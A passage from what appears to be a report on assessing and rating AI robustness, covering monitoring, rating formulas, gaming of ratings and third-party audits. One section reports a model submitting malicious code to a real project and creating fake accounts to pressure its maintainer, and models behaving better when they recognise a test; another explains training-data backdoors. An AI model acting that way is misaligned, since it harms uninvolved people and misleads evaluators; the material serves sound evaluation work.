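After launch, an operator can monitor a system's inputs, its outputs and the quality of its results. Inputs are the easiest to monitor, with the population stability index or a similar measure. Output data, such as the number of alerts per day or the share that engineers dismiss, are also readily available. Quality matters most, but it often can't be measured until later. Engineers can judge an alert within hours, but they may learn of a missed fault only when customers complain, or they may never learn of it.

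Every monitored quantity needs a threshold at which someone investigates. Suppose the operator checks all 205 counters for drift once a week, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. It would get about ten false alarms a week, and engineers would soon ignore them. A 0.1% rate would reduce this to about 11 a year, but drift would have to be larger or last longer before anyone noticed it.

Small samples cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a real decline. If engineers judge 50 alerts a month and 65% are normally right, the monthly percentage will often vary by up to 13 percentage points by chance. A real fall to 55%, below the 60% that the operator's engineers said they could accept, might go unnoticed for several months. The operator could combine results over a longer period, but would then react more slowly to a sudden failure.

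Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is often the quickest remedy after a bad update. Engineers have to restore everything that belongs together, including the model, the software that prepares its data and the alert limits. Without version control, a record of every version and change, problems become impossible to reproduce, according to the British framework. Rollback doesn't help when the world has changed rather than the software, because the earlier model is even further out of date. Nor does it undo actions the system has already taken. If an agent has restarted the wrong cells, for example, restoring the agent doesn't reconnect the dropped calls. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore lists unrecovered effects as a separate measurement for AI agents.

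Time to recovery runs from the start of a failure to the return of acceptable behaviour. It includes the time to notice the failure, find its cause, repair it and check the repair. If staff review monitoring results only at the end of each month, a failure can last for weeks even when a rollback takes ten minutes.

Faster recovery can improve a system as much as fewer failures can. Suppose each of the four components in the earlier chain runs for an average of 49 days and then takes one day to recover. It works for

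49 / (49 + 1) = 98% of the time.

If engineers cut the recovery time to six hours, the figure rises to

49 / (49 + 0.25) ≈ 99.5%,

and the chain of four works about 98% of the time instead of 92%, assuming independent failures. The components still break down almost exactly as often. In the terms used earlier, the system has become more resilient but no more robust.

### Systems that keep learning

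Some systems continue to learn from new data after launch. They can adapt to drift without waiting for engineers, but their outputs may influence the data they learn from. European law also addresses this risk, known as a feedback loop.

A feedback loop can train a system to treat its correct warnings as false alarms. If the detector raises an alert and engineers fix the problem before any calls fail, the record shows an alert followed by normal service. A system trained on such records may learn to treat the pattern as harmless. The same could happen in a hospital if doctors respond to an alert by treating a patient early and prevent sepsis.

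Automation bias makes this worse. If engineers confirm 70% of the detector's mistakes and the detector is trained on their judgements, most of its mistakes will be labelled as correct. It will then probably repeat them with more confidence, and its measured accuracy may rise because the labels agree with its outputs.

A system can also miss a slow failure if its baseline shifts along with the failure. Suppose it raises an alert when a counter is more than 20% above the previous month's average. If dropped calls rose by 10% a month, they would more than double in eight months without triggering an alert.

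Operators can guard against this by testing every update on a fixed set of old cases that experts labelled without seeing the system's outputs, and by running a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. They can also set one limit that never changes, such as a maximum share of dropped calls. For a system that learns continuously, the operator has to decide how much change counts as a new version. One option is to save a copy every week and treat each copy as an update.

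### When to assess again

A robustness claim applies to a named version under stated conditions, so it lapses when either changes. The British framework advises teams to retest a model whenever there are new data, a new release or changes to the pipeline. Changes in staff and surroundings can matter just as much. A practical list of triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
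| New site or new group of users | Comparison of local data with training data, model tests on local records, choice of alert threshold |
| New model version, including a supplier's | Model tests and integration tests |
| New data source, unit or software library | Replay of old records through the whole system, fault injection |
| Fewer engineers or many more alerts | Planted errors and review times |
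| A monitored result misses its acceptance criterion | Every claim that depends on that result |
| Serious failure or near miss | The conditions of the failure, then similar ones |
| A year without any of these | A sample of all the tests |

The last row is there because many small changes can add up without any of them crossing a threshold. An operator that had to run every test after every minor update would soon stop updating, which carries its own risks. It makes sense to run a short set of tests after every minor update and save the expensive ones for larger changes.

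### What an assessor can score

Some properties at these stages vary by degree, and an assessor can measure them. Others are arrangements that either exist or don't.

| Stage | Quantities to score | Present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Errors caught, right outputs overturned, time per review, share of cases needing review, performance without AI | Authority to override the system, a route to a senior colleague, a record of overrides |
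| Integration | Share of time the system works, injected faults detected, quality of results in fallback mode | A list of shared dependencies, a written fallback plan, a supplier's duty to announce updates |
| Deployment | Drift, false alarms per month, time to detection, time to recovery, differences between sites | A saved earlier version, someone responsible for monitoring, written triggers for a new assessment |

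Official checklists rely heavily on the second kind. The US Department of Defense's checklist for responsible AI (RAI), *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes questions on whether each component has been tested alone and together with the others, and whether the tests covered drift and human error. These questions are sensible, but a supplier could truthfully answer that it had run integration tests even if its system had failed half of them.

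Turning these answers into points would make them look more precise than they are, since two written fallback plans are not twice as good as one. It is often better to test the arrangement and measure the result. For example, an assessor can ask engineers to restore last month's version of the detector on a test system and time them. If this takes 20 minutes, the operator can report that as the recovery time. The test may also show that the rollback plan doesn't work in practice, as when restoration takes three days because nobody saved the old alert limits.

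## Turning many measurements into one rating

An assessor who completes all five stages has results in many units, such as the share of errors people catch, the minutes a system takes to recover and a population stability index. A buyer comparing two products would often prefer a single grade. The designers of a rating can combine the results into one grade in several ways, and their choice can determine which product ranks higher.

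Suppose an operator is choosing between two fault detectors, and assessors have already converted the results for each stage into a score from 0 to 100:

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 90 | 70 |
| Model | 90 | 70 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 90 | 70 |
| Integration | 90 | 70 |
| Deployment | 20 | 70 |

System A is excellent until something goes wrong after launch, when it is slow to recover. System B is fair at everything.

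### Six ways to combine the scores

A **weighted average** multiplies each score s by a weight w and adds the results:

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, A gets 76 and B gets 70. Points at one stage replace points at another at a fixed rate, so A would win even with a deployment score of zero, because its average would still be 72.

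The **geometric mean** multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root:

rating = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅)^(1/5).

The geometric mean gives A about 67 and B 70. Low scores count for more than in the plain average, and a zero at any stage makes the whole rating zero. A's supplier also has more reason to improve deployment than the model, because ten more points for deployment would raise A's geometric mean from 67 to 72, while ten more for the model would raise it only to 68. In the plain average, either improvement would add two points.

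A scheme can also use the **lowest score**, which is 20 for A and 70 for B. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this rule in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They divide a system's life into stages, from defining its purpose to monitoring it, and split each stage into subcategories that assessors grade from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). A single 1 in any subcategory limits the stage's rating to 2 out of 4, and the overall rating equals that of the worst stage. A stage rating of 1 means that the assessors didn't get enough access to judge, so a supplier can't improve its result by withholding records.

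The drawback of these rules is that very different failures can lead to the same overall rating. A team that keeps no accessible records of its deployment decisions gets the same overall 2 as a team that cannot switch off a harmful model. The assessors' report also gives the rating for each stage, so readers can at least see which stage to examine.

With a **minimum for every stage**, a system must reach the minimum at each stage before it is rated by its average. If the minimum is 50, A fails and B is rated 70. If the minimum is 20, both pass and A is rated higher because it has the higher average.

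In a scheme of **ordered levels**, a system must meet the requirements of one level before it can reach the next. Suppose a scheme awards one level per stage, in the order of the table, for a score of at least 60. System A stops at level 4 and system B reaches level 5. If the pass mark is 80, system A still reaches level 4, but system B fails at the data stage and gets level 0. The order of the stages also matters. If deployment came first, system A would get level 0 with either pass mark.

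Finally, a **profile** reports the five scores without a total. It shows that A is better at four stages and B at one, and the operator decides how much the fifth stage matters. Sometimes the operator is the right one to decide, because operators' needs differ. An operator whose engineers can watch the most important counters during an outage may not mind slow recovery, but one that has moved those engineers to other work probably should be concerned about it.

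| Method | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 76 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 67 | 70 | B |
| Lowest score | 20 | 70 | B |
| Minimum of 50 per stage, then average | Fails | 70 | B |
| Ordered levels, pass mark 60 | Level 4 | Level 5 | B |
| Ordered levels, pass mark 80 | Level 4 | Level 0 | A |
| Profile | 90, 90, 90, 90, 20 | 70 at every stage | Depends on the buyer |

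The same issues arise outside AI. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries by combining many statistics, covers averages, geometric means and methods that don't let a strength on one measure make up for a weakness on another. It also recalculates a ranking of countries' technological achievement with different weights and aggregation methods. The designers of a robustness rating could do the same with a few real products before choosing a formula.

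### Six levels of robustness

Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, propose a scheme of ordered levels specifically for robustness. They work at IBM Research, and modelled the levels on the six levels of driving automation, which run from none to full. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the fault detector:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond standard training | Works on readings like those in the training data |
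| 1 | Natural distribution shifts | Works in a new suburb |
| 2 | The worst case of a single risk | Withstands deliberate tampering with counters |
| 3 | Several selected risks | Also copes with missing counters |
| 4 | All known risks together | Also resists poisoned training data |
| 5 | Alignment with human values and user feedback, and the ability to add new protection automatically | Adapts to a new kind of attack without waiting for engineers |

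Chen and Das's example for level 1 is a program that recognises traffic signs whatever the sky behind them looks like. Testers can probably check this level with a fixed set of examples, but from level 2 they have to search for failures. The known risks at level 4 include backdoors. To create one, an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some of the training examples and changes their labels. The model then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, which lets the attacker control the output. Ordinary tests are therefore unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

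Under this proposal, a law could require a higher level for riskier uses. The levels are easy to explain, and each covers more risks than the one below, but a regulator would have to fill several gaps before using them. The levels have no thresholds, so nobody can tell how much accuracy a level 2 system may lose under attack. Two systems at level 2 could resist different risks. A system could also withstand tampering but fail in a new suburb, so it would fit the description of level 2 but not level 1. Level 4 depends on what people know, so a system could lose it as soon as researchers discover a new kind of attack. Because the levels sort risks rather than stages, system A might receive a high level for its model while its deployment score stayed at 20.

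Chen and Das suggest that the levels could help ISO groups working on trustworthiness and on AI safety, but do not grade any actual system. Existing graded scales from standards bodies measure other properties. Agarwal and Nene list an IEEE standard with testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, an ITU recommendation that grades how intelligently software manages parts of a mobile network, and India's fairness rating.

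### The case for a single grade

A single index is much easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, as the OECD points out, although people often misread one when they can't see how it was put together. Convenience alone doesn't justify the number, however. The argument that an average is a fair summary of robustness depends on four premises:

1. Results from different stages can share a scale.
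2. Someone can justify the weights.
3. Strength at one stage offsets weakness at another.
4. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

The other methods depend on fewer of these conditions. Taking the lowest score as the rating requires no weights and doesn't let high scores offset low ones, but it requires a common scale, because an assessor has to know that 20 for deployment is worse than 90 for data. A profile requires only that the tests resemble real use.

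**A common scale** is hard to build because the choice of endpoints can change which system ranks higher. Suppose the deployment score depends only on recovery time, with 100 points for instant recovery and none for an hour or more. System A takes 48 minutes and gets 20, while B takes 18 minutes and gets 70. If the scale instead reached zero at 24 hours, A would get 97 and B would get 99. A would then beat B on the average, the geometric mean and the lowest score, although neither detector's recovery time had changed.

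Designers can reduce this problem by tying the scale to acceptance criteria. For example, they could decide that 60 points always means "just good enough for this use" and set the other scores from there. If the operator can tolerate an outage of 24 minutes, then a 24-minute outage scores 60. A score of 60 would then mean the same thing for data as for deployment. A score of 80 might not, because someone still has to decide how much better than acceptable each result is. Each grade would also apply to only one use, since a hospital and a mobile operator would have different criteria.

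**The weights** can decide the result too. If deployment has weight w and the other four stages share the rest equally, A's average is

90(1 − w) + 20w = 90 − 70w,

and B's is always 70. A wins if w is below 2/7, or about 29%, and B wins if it is above. No experiment can show that 25% is right and 30% is wrong. Designers can derive weights from the way scores vary together across products, but this shows which measurements overlap, not which failures do the most harm. They can ask experts, who may disagree. The OECD's handbook also covers a method called "benefit of the doubt", which gives each candidate the weights that suit it best. With only these two candidates, both would get full marks, because A could put all its weight on data and B could put all its weight on deployment.

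But a comparison doesn't always need exact weights. If every expert gives deployment a weight between 10% and 25%, A's average lies between 72.5 and 83, so A scores higher with any of their weights. If the experts' weights range from 10% to 40%, A's average could be as low as 62, and the assessor should report that the average doesn't establish which system rates higher.

**Offsetting** is perhaps the most doubtful premise. A detector with an excellent model is useless during an outage, and better training data won't restore it any sooner. The stages often depend on each other like links in a chain, so adding up their strengths doesn't give the strength of the whole system.

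Some stages do compensate for one another, though. A model that makes fewer errors can make up for busier engineers who catch fewer of them. This justifies letting the scores for the model and its supervisors partly offset each other, but not letting either offset the recovery time. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum for every stage and average the stage scores only for systems that meet them all. This excludes systems with failures that no other stage can repair, and the average then distinguishes among the usable systems that remain.

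### Systems that behave differently in tests

Engineers can make test conditions for an ordinary fault detector resemble use by replaying records from the live network, and the detector cannot distinguish these from live data. But advanced language models sometimes recognise a test, and if they behave better when they do, their scores will be too high.

An investigation published in October 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) shows how much this can matter. During one of AISI's cybersecurity exercises in July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such behaviour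 was. Each exercise had a target that the model was allowed to attack, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and none (Opus 5.5). A rating based on these figures would show a large improvement, but AISI can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it respects the limits it has been given, and the later models raised the possibility much more often.

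A small calculation shows the possible size of the error. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its measured failure rate is

0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 10% = 1%.

If it never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate in use could be 10%, ten times as high.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A model may take risks in an apparent simulation that it would avoid on a live network, so the 32% could be too high.

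A rating can also depend on whether the test asks a model questions or observes its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues used an edited summary of Mythos 5's earlier work to restart the July exercise in a simulation, then gradually added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run even after 16 additions. An assessor who relied on questions would have given it a good score for behaviour that it failed to show in the simulation.

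Tests still provide useful evidence despite these findings, but failures and passes should be weighed differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has stated that its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognised the test, so a rating should give it less credit. Assessors can also report how often a model recognised the test and compare its behaviour in the runs where it did and didn't.

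Developers do not always supply this information. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. It objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Without such an estimate, a buyer who knows the score may be wrong cannot tell which way to adjust it.

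### How nursing homes gained stars

A rating can also become less accurate because those it grades respond to it. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, gives nursing homes one to five stars. The share of homes with four or five stars rose from 35% in 2009 to 55% in 2013, according to Brookings' *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016). Supporters can read this rise as real improvement, while sceptics suspect that homes learned to manipulate their ratings.

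The formula made it possible for homes to inflate their ratings. Government inspectors visit each home and set an initial rating. The home then reports its own staffing and quality figures, which can add or subtract up to two stars, so a home with two stars from its inspection could reach four. Brookings found no auditing system to catch inflated figures, and homes had a financial reason to inflate them. After the ratings came out, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8% and that of five-star homes rose by more than 6%.

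Hellegaard (2018) reports that researchers at two American universities found systematic evidence that nursing homes in California had inflated their figures. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* puts the share at 6% or more and adds that larger and for-profit homes were particularly prone to flawed reporting. The 6% is a minimum from one state, so it doesn't show how much of the national rise was false. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a campaigning group, cites a 2014 newspaper investigation of 50 homes on the government's own watch list for poor care. Nearly two-thirds of them had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures. Officials announced soon afterwards that they would rely less on self-reported data.

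An AI rating that mixed independent tests with a supplier's own figures would have the same weakness. Suppose system B's supplier reports the scores for data, human oversight and integration, and adds 10 points to each. B's average rises from 70 to 76, level with A. Its lowest score stays at 70 because the model and deployment scores haven't changed. A rule based on the lowest score is therefore harder to manipulate in this case, but it would be very easy to manipulate if the supplier reported the score for the weakest stage.

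An AI supplier can also raise a score without reporting anything false by training the system on the published tests. Nursing homes can do something similar when they know what inspectors will look at. Assessors can respond by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly, though replacing tests makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### Error margins and grade boundaries

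Every stage score comes from a limited number of tests, so it has a margin of error, and the overall grade inherits it. Suppose each of the five scores has a 95% margin of 10 points and the errors are independent. In an average they partly cancel out, which leaves a margin of

10 / √5 ≈ 4.5 points.

The margin for the difference between two such averages is about 6.3 points, so A's 6-point lead over B could be due to chance. B's 3-point lead on the geometric mean is even less certain, because its margin is about 9 points. A's low score makes its geometric mean especially sensitive to error at the deployment stage. Only the lowest scores, 20 and 70, are clearly different.

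Using the lowest score as the rating can also underrate a system because of measurement error. If B's true score is 70 at every stage, some of its measured scores will fall below 70 by chance, and the rule takes the lowest, so B would get about 64 on average. For a system that is equally good at every stage or subcategory, this penalty grows as a scheme adds more of them.

The choice of weights also adds uncertainty, beyond sampling error. If the weight on deployment could reasonably be anywhere between 10% and 40%, A's average could range from 62 to 83, much wider than the 4.5 points either side from testing. An honest label for A might read: "76, plus or minus 4.5 from testing; 62 to 83 depending on the weights; lowest stage: deployment, 20." This is longer than a letter or a row of stars, but it would fit on a product page and show buyers the result most likely to cause trouble.

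When a scheme has grade boundaries, a small measurement error can change a system's grade. Suppose the top grade requires an average of 75 or more. A system with a true average of 74 and a margin of error of 4.5 points has about a one in three chance of getting it. If the supplier is allowed three attempts and the best one counts, the chance rises to about 70%. Assessors should therefore combine the results of all attempts instead of taking the highest.

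The scheme also has to decide who bears the risk of a mistake near the boundary. It could award the top grade only when the whole margin lies above 75, so a system would need a measured average of at least 79.5. Few systems would get the grade undeservedly, but A would miss it with its 76, and so would many systems whose true average was 77 or 78. This stricter rule is probably right where a failure could hurt someone. For a detector that only advises engineers, it might be enough to award the grade at 75 and mark any result within 4.5 points of the boundary as provisional.

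More testing narrows the margin, but slowly. To show that A's 76 is above 75, assessors would need to cut the margin from 4.5 points to less than 1, which takes about 20 times as many tests. It makes sense to run the extra tests on borderline systems and stop early on clear cases. AISI has released a tool for language models, optstop, that works similarly, testing further where uncertainty is high and stopping once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Assessors have to fix the stopping rule in advance and base it on precision. If they stopped as soon as the average rose above 75, they would favour systems that had a lucky run.

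Extra tests can't settle a boundary that depends on judgement. In the scheme of Kim and colleagues, a team that has documented "some" of its processes at a stage gets a 2 for that subcategory, and a team that has documented "most" gets a 3. If all the other scores are 3 or above, the choice between "some" and "most" determines whether the system receives the top rating or the one below. Two assessors could grade such cases independently, and the scheme's operators could publish how often they disagree.

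## Who assesses a system, and on what evidence

If a supplier gives its own fault detector 90 out of 100, a buyer has less reason to trust the score than if an independent laboratory had awarded it. In self-declaration, the supplier tests its product and states that it meets the criteria. In third-party assessment, an independent organisation runs the tests or checks the supplier's evidence. A regulator can also assess products itself. Many schemes mix these approaches. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets suppliers of some high-risk systems assess their own products but requires an outside body to assess others.

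### Costs and likely mistakes

Self-declaration is usually the cheapest and fastest option, and Indian industry has asked for it. The supplier already has the model, the data and engineers who know the weak points, and it can retest on the day of an update. If the supplier errs, it will probably be by passing a system that should fail, because it chooses the tests, loses sales if the results are bad, and may overlook in testing what it overlooked in design.

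Third-party assessment adds fees and delay. Some of the best evidence comes from cyber security, where certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average. Many firms opted out because of the cost, according to a 2021 survey cited in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a British government plan. An operator that retrained its fault detector every three months would have replaced the model two to four times while waiting for such a certificate.

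Outside assessors can miss weaknesses because they see too little of the system. They can also be lenient, because the supplier often chooses and pays them. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of passing a system that deserves to fail. A supplier that hires three and publishes only a favourable result has a

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

chance of getting one, if the auditors' mistakes are independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

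A regulator doesn't depend on the supplier for income and may have legal powers to demand records. But the public or the industry has to pay for its staff, and it may struggle to hire people who understand the newest systems. A regulator that falls behind could pass a product that resists only older attacks, or keep a good product off the market for months. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue against relying entirely on governments, though they did not measure how well regulators perform.

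### What one team found by testing its own system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives some support to the argument that developers are well placed to find faults. The researchers rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces for an interactive film, then assessed it with a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

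The rebuilt program was right about 54% of the time, which matched the original's documentation reasonably well. But the team also found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Spreading confidence evenly across the four possible emotions would give 25%, so the scores were almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. An outsider who read only the accuracy figures would have missed this. The team then enlarged the network and added new images, and accuracy rose to 68% on a partly different set of images.

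The same study illustrates the weakness of self-declaration. The team required at least 60% accuracy, which the new model achieved overall but not for people aged 70 and over (46%) or on blurred images (55%). The developers accepted the result for older people because they could not find more training images and older people were not the film's main audience. They accepted the result for blurred images because they could control blur in the installation. These may be good reasons for an art installation, but the developers were judging their own system.

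They also counted a rise in confidence to 79% as an improvement. But the model's accuracy is 68%, so it now seems overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and an independent assessor might well have objected.

### Why buyers want an outsider

The strongest argument for independent checks is the conflict of interest, and the inflated figures from American nursing homes show that it can affect a real rating. Another argument is comparability. Epic and the University of Michigan got different results for the same sepsis model partly because they defined sepsis differently. An outside assessor who applied one definition to several products would at least give buyers figures they could compare.

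Imperial College London found that British defence and security organisations want third-party assurance partly because they lack the skilled staff to test products themselves and want independent tests of suppliers' claims.

There is less evidence that outsiders find more faults. Kim and colleagues tried their third-party method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They found problems specific to each system, and six experts gave their views on the method. But two systems are too few to show that an internal team would have done worse.

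Self-declaration is probably enough for a detector that only advises engineers, if the operator can check the claims by replaying its own records. Independent assessment is easier to justify when a failure could hurt people who had no say in buying the system, such as callers to emergency services.

As a cheaper compromise, the supplier can run every test and an outsider can repeat a random sample. If the supplier inflated 5 of 50 results and the outsider repeated 10 of the tests, the outsider would have about a 69% chance of catching at least one inflated result. This works only if the outsider has enough access to repeat the tests.

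### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels of access to an AI system. With **black-box access**, an assessor can only send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. With **white-box access**, an assessor can also examine the model's internals, including the numbers it learned in training and the calculations between input and output. **Outside-the-box access** covers documents, code, training data and records of development and use, and an assessor can have it with or without access to the model.

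The table applies these levels to the detector in the packet core:

| Access | Claim an assessor could support | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | At least 60% of alerts were right when ten counters were empty | A hidden trigger that no test input happened to contain |
| White-box | No error of up to 1% in the counters changes this decision | Test records that also appeared in the training data |
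| Outside-the-box | The test data were new to the model, and the supplier tested only one version | Behaviour that the supplier never tested or recorded |

Black-box access is enough to disprove many claims about a system, but it is harder to support a claim that way. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

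White-box access allows stronger attacks. An assessor can calculate how a small change to each input would affect the output, and use this to search for a damaging combination of changes. If the search fails, that is better evidence of robustness than if the assessor had only guessed from the outputs. White-box access also makes proofs possible, because an assessor has to know the network's formulas to calculate bounds on its outputs.

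Assessors can answer some questions about a test only from records. In the earlier example of a supplier with 14 versions, each version had a small chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. An assessor who saw only the version that passed could not correct for the other 13, however thoroughly they examined its internals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides direct evidence about the system. The paper also describes the results as faithful to behaviour in practice, which is too optimistic for models that can recognise a test. Black-box access is still a fair minimum, because an assessor who can't query the system has to take the supplier's word for how it behaves.

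Suppliers have reason to worry about wider access, since a leaked model could help competitors and attackers. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as letting assessors run their own programs on the model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room under a strict contract.

Brundage and colleagues combine access and time into four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI:

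| Level | Typical length | Access and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, plus limited company information |
| 2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs and staff interviews; auditors repeat some of the company's tests |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models and freedom to examine any concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Verification strong enough to detect active deception |

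As of January 2026, level 1 was considered achievable and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. A robustness rating could include the level of access beside the grade.

### What a robustness audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records for relevance and quality, to compile requirements for robustness audits. They derived 43 "meta-requirements" in 16 categories, each stating what any auditing method should address but leaving the choice of method open. For example, an audit should define the system's boundary, check the quality of the test data, state what the auditor could not inspect, and specify what changes call for a new assessment.

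The team then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the list. It kept 128 of the 143 responses, which gave 5,504 ratings. Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of these ratings, were neutral in 12.9% and disagreed in 5.9%. Support was highest, at 88.3%, for making audit tools compatible with the system's existing software and equipment.

Owotogbe and colleagues classed 41 requirements as "strongly supported", which required agreement from at least 75% of respondents, or 96 people. Two received weaker support:

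- **Giving priority to the stakeholders most exposed to failures or best able to contribute** had the agreement of 92 people (71.9%).
- **Assessing changes to training that are meant to improve robustness**, such as training on adversarial examples, had the agreement of 94 (73.4%).

The second result may partly reflect the wording. The survey results describe this requirement as *applying* the changes, which is a job for engineers, and one respondent warned of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final list, auditors only assess whether the changes work.

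The difference between the two classes is small. Ninety-seven people agreed with the requirement for independent review, one more than necessary, though only five disagreed and the rest were neutral.

In 586 usable or partly usable comments, respondents mostly asked for refinements. Many wanted common terms and measures without compulsory tools, and lighter checks for low-risk systems. Some warned that human reviewers might approve results without scrutiny, or that an attractive dashboard might replace properly documented evidence.

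Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected components from other companies, so the team added a 44th requirement after the survey, which means no respondent rated it. Auditors must identify outside models, data, software and services, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how restricted access to them limits the audit's conclusion. An auditor of the fault detector would have to consider, for example, the outside language model that writes its reports.

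The survey is weak evidence of professional consensus. About 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. The response rate was 8.3%, so people who already liked the idea may also have been overrepresented. Deloitte, which sells audit services, helped fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

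Nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. They make a useful checklist, but there is no evidence yet that auditors who follow it find more faults or reach more consistent conclusions. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest asking several auditors to assess the same system and comparing their results.

### Checking the checkers

In accreditation, a national body assesses whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. In Britain this body is UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

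Certificates under this standard typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, so evidence about its adoption is limited, as *LAAF* (2026) notes.

A buyer could easily read too much into such a certificate. Suppose UKAS has checked and accredited a certifier, which has approved the company that makes the fault detector after checking that the company has a process for finding and handling AI risks. Neither UKAS nor the certifier has necessarily tested the detector with missing counters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that the certificate covers an organisation's process and gives no assurance that a particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

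Accreditation for robustness would need to test the assessors' practical skill. An accreditor could give several laboratories the same detector with ten planted weaknesses and count how many each one found. For the most advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

### The market and one robustness service

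The roadmap put Britain's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. Third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market. The government forecast that it would grow to £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if barriers to AI adoption came down.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified four obstacles to AI assurance: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little joint research. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no accredited organisation issued them. The department judged the market too immature to rely on accrediting firms, so it chose to start with professional standards for individuals. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* says the work now has several leaders, including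 BCS, the professional body for computing, which is responsible for professional standards. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products, so it would not by itself produce a robustness certificate for a fault detector.

Some companies already sell robustness assessments. *글로벌 AI 견고성 인증에 씽크포비엘 기술 쓰인다* (정, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper article, reports that the French firm Numalis is combining its tools, which are based on the ISO/IEC 24029 series, with technology from the Korean firm ThinkforBL. Numalis contributes automated model testing, and ThinkforBL contributes methods for designing test data and finding bias in it. They plan to sell a joint product for certifying high-risk AI in fields such as aviation and defence.

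The article credits Numalis with more than 80% of the market but does not define the market or give a source for the figure. It also credits the firm with a central role in writing the standard, which suggests expertise but gives Numalis a commercial interest in how customers interpret it. A buyer offered a certificate from such a service should ask which part of the series the assessors used, which version of the system they tested, who set the thresholds and whether an accreditation body has examined the certifier.

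## Voluntary frameworks in India, the United States and Singapore

Most of the criteria an assessor could use to certify an AI system's robustness are voluntary. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) has proposed rating the robustness of AI systems in telecom. NIST, a United States agency, publishes a framework that results in documented decisions rather than a grade. Singapore's AI Verify produces a report containing test results and checklist answers.

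### TEC's draft robustness standard

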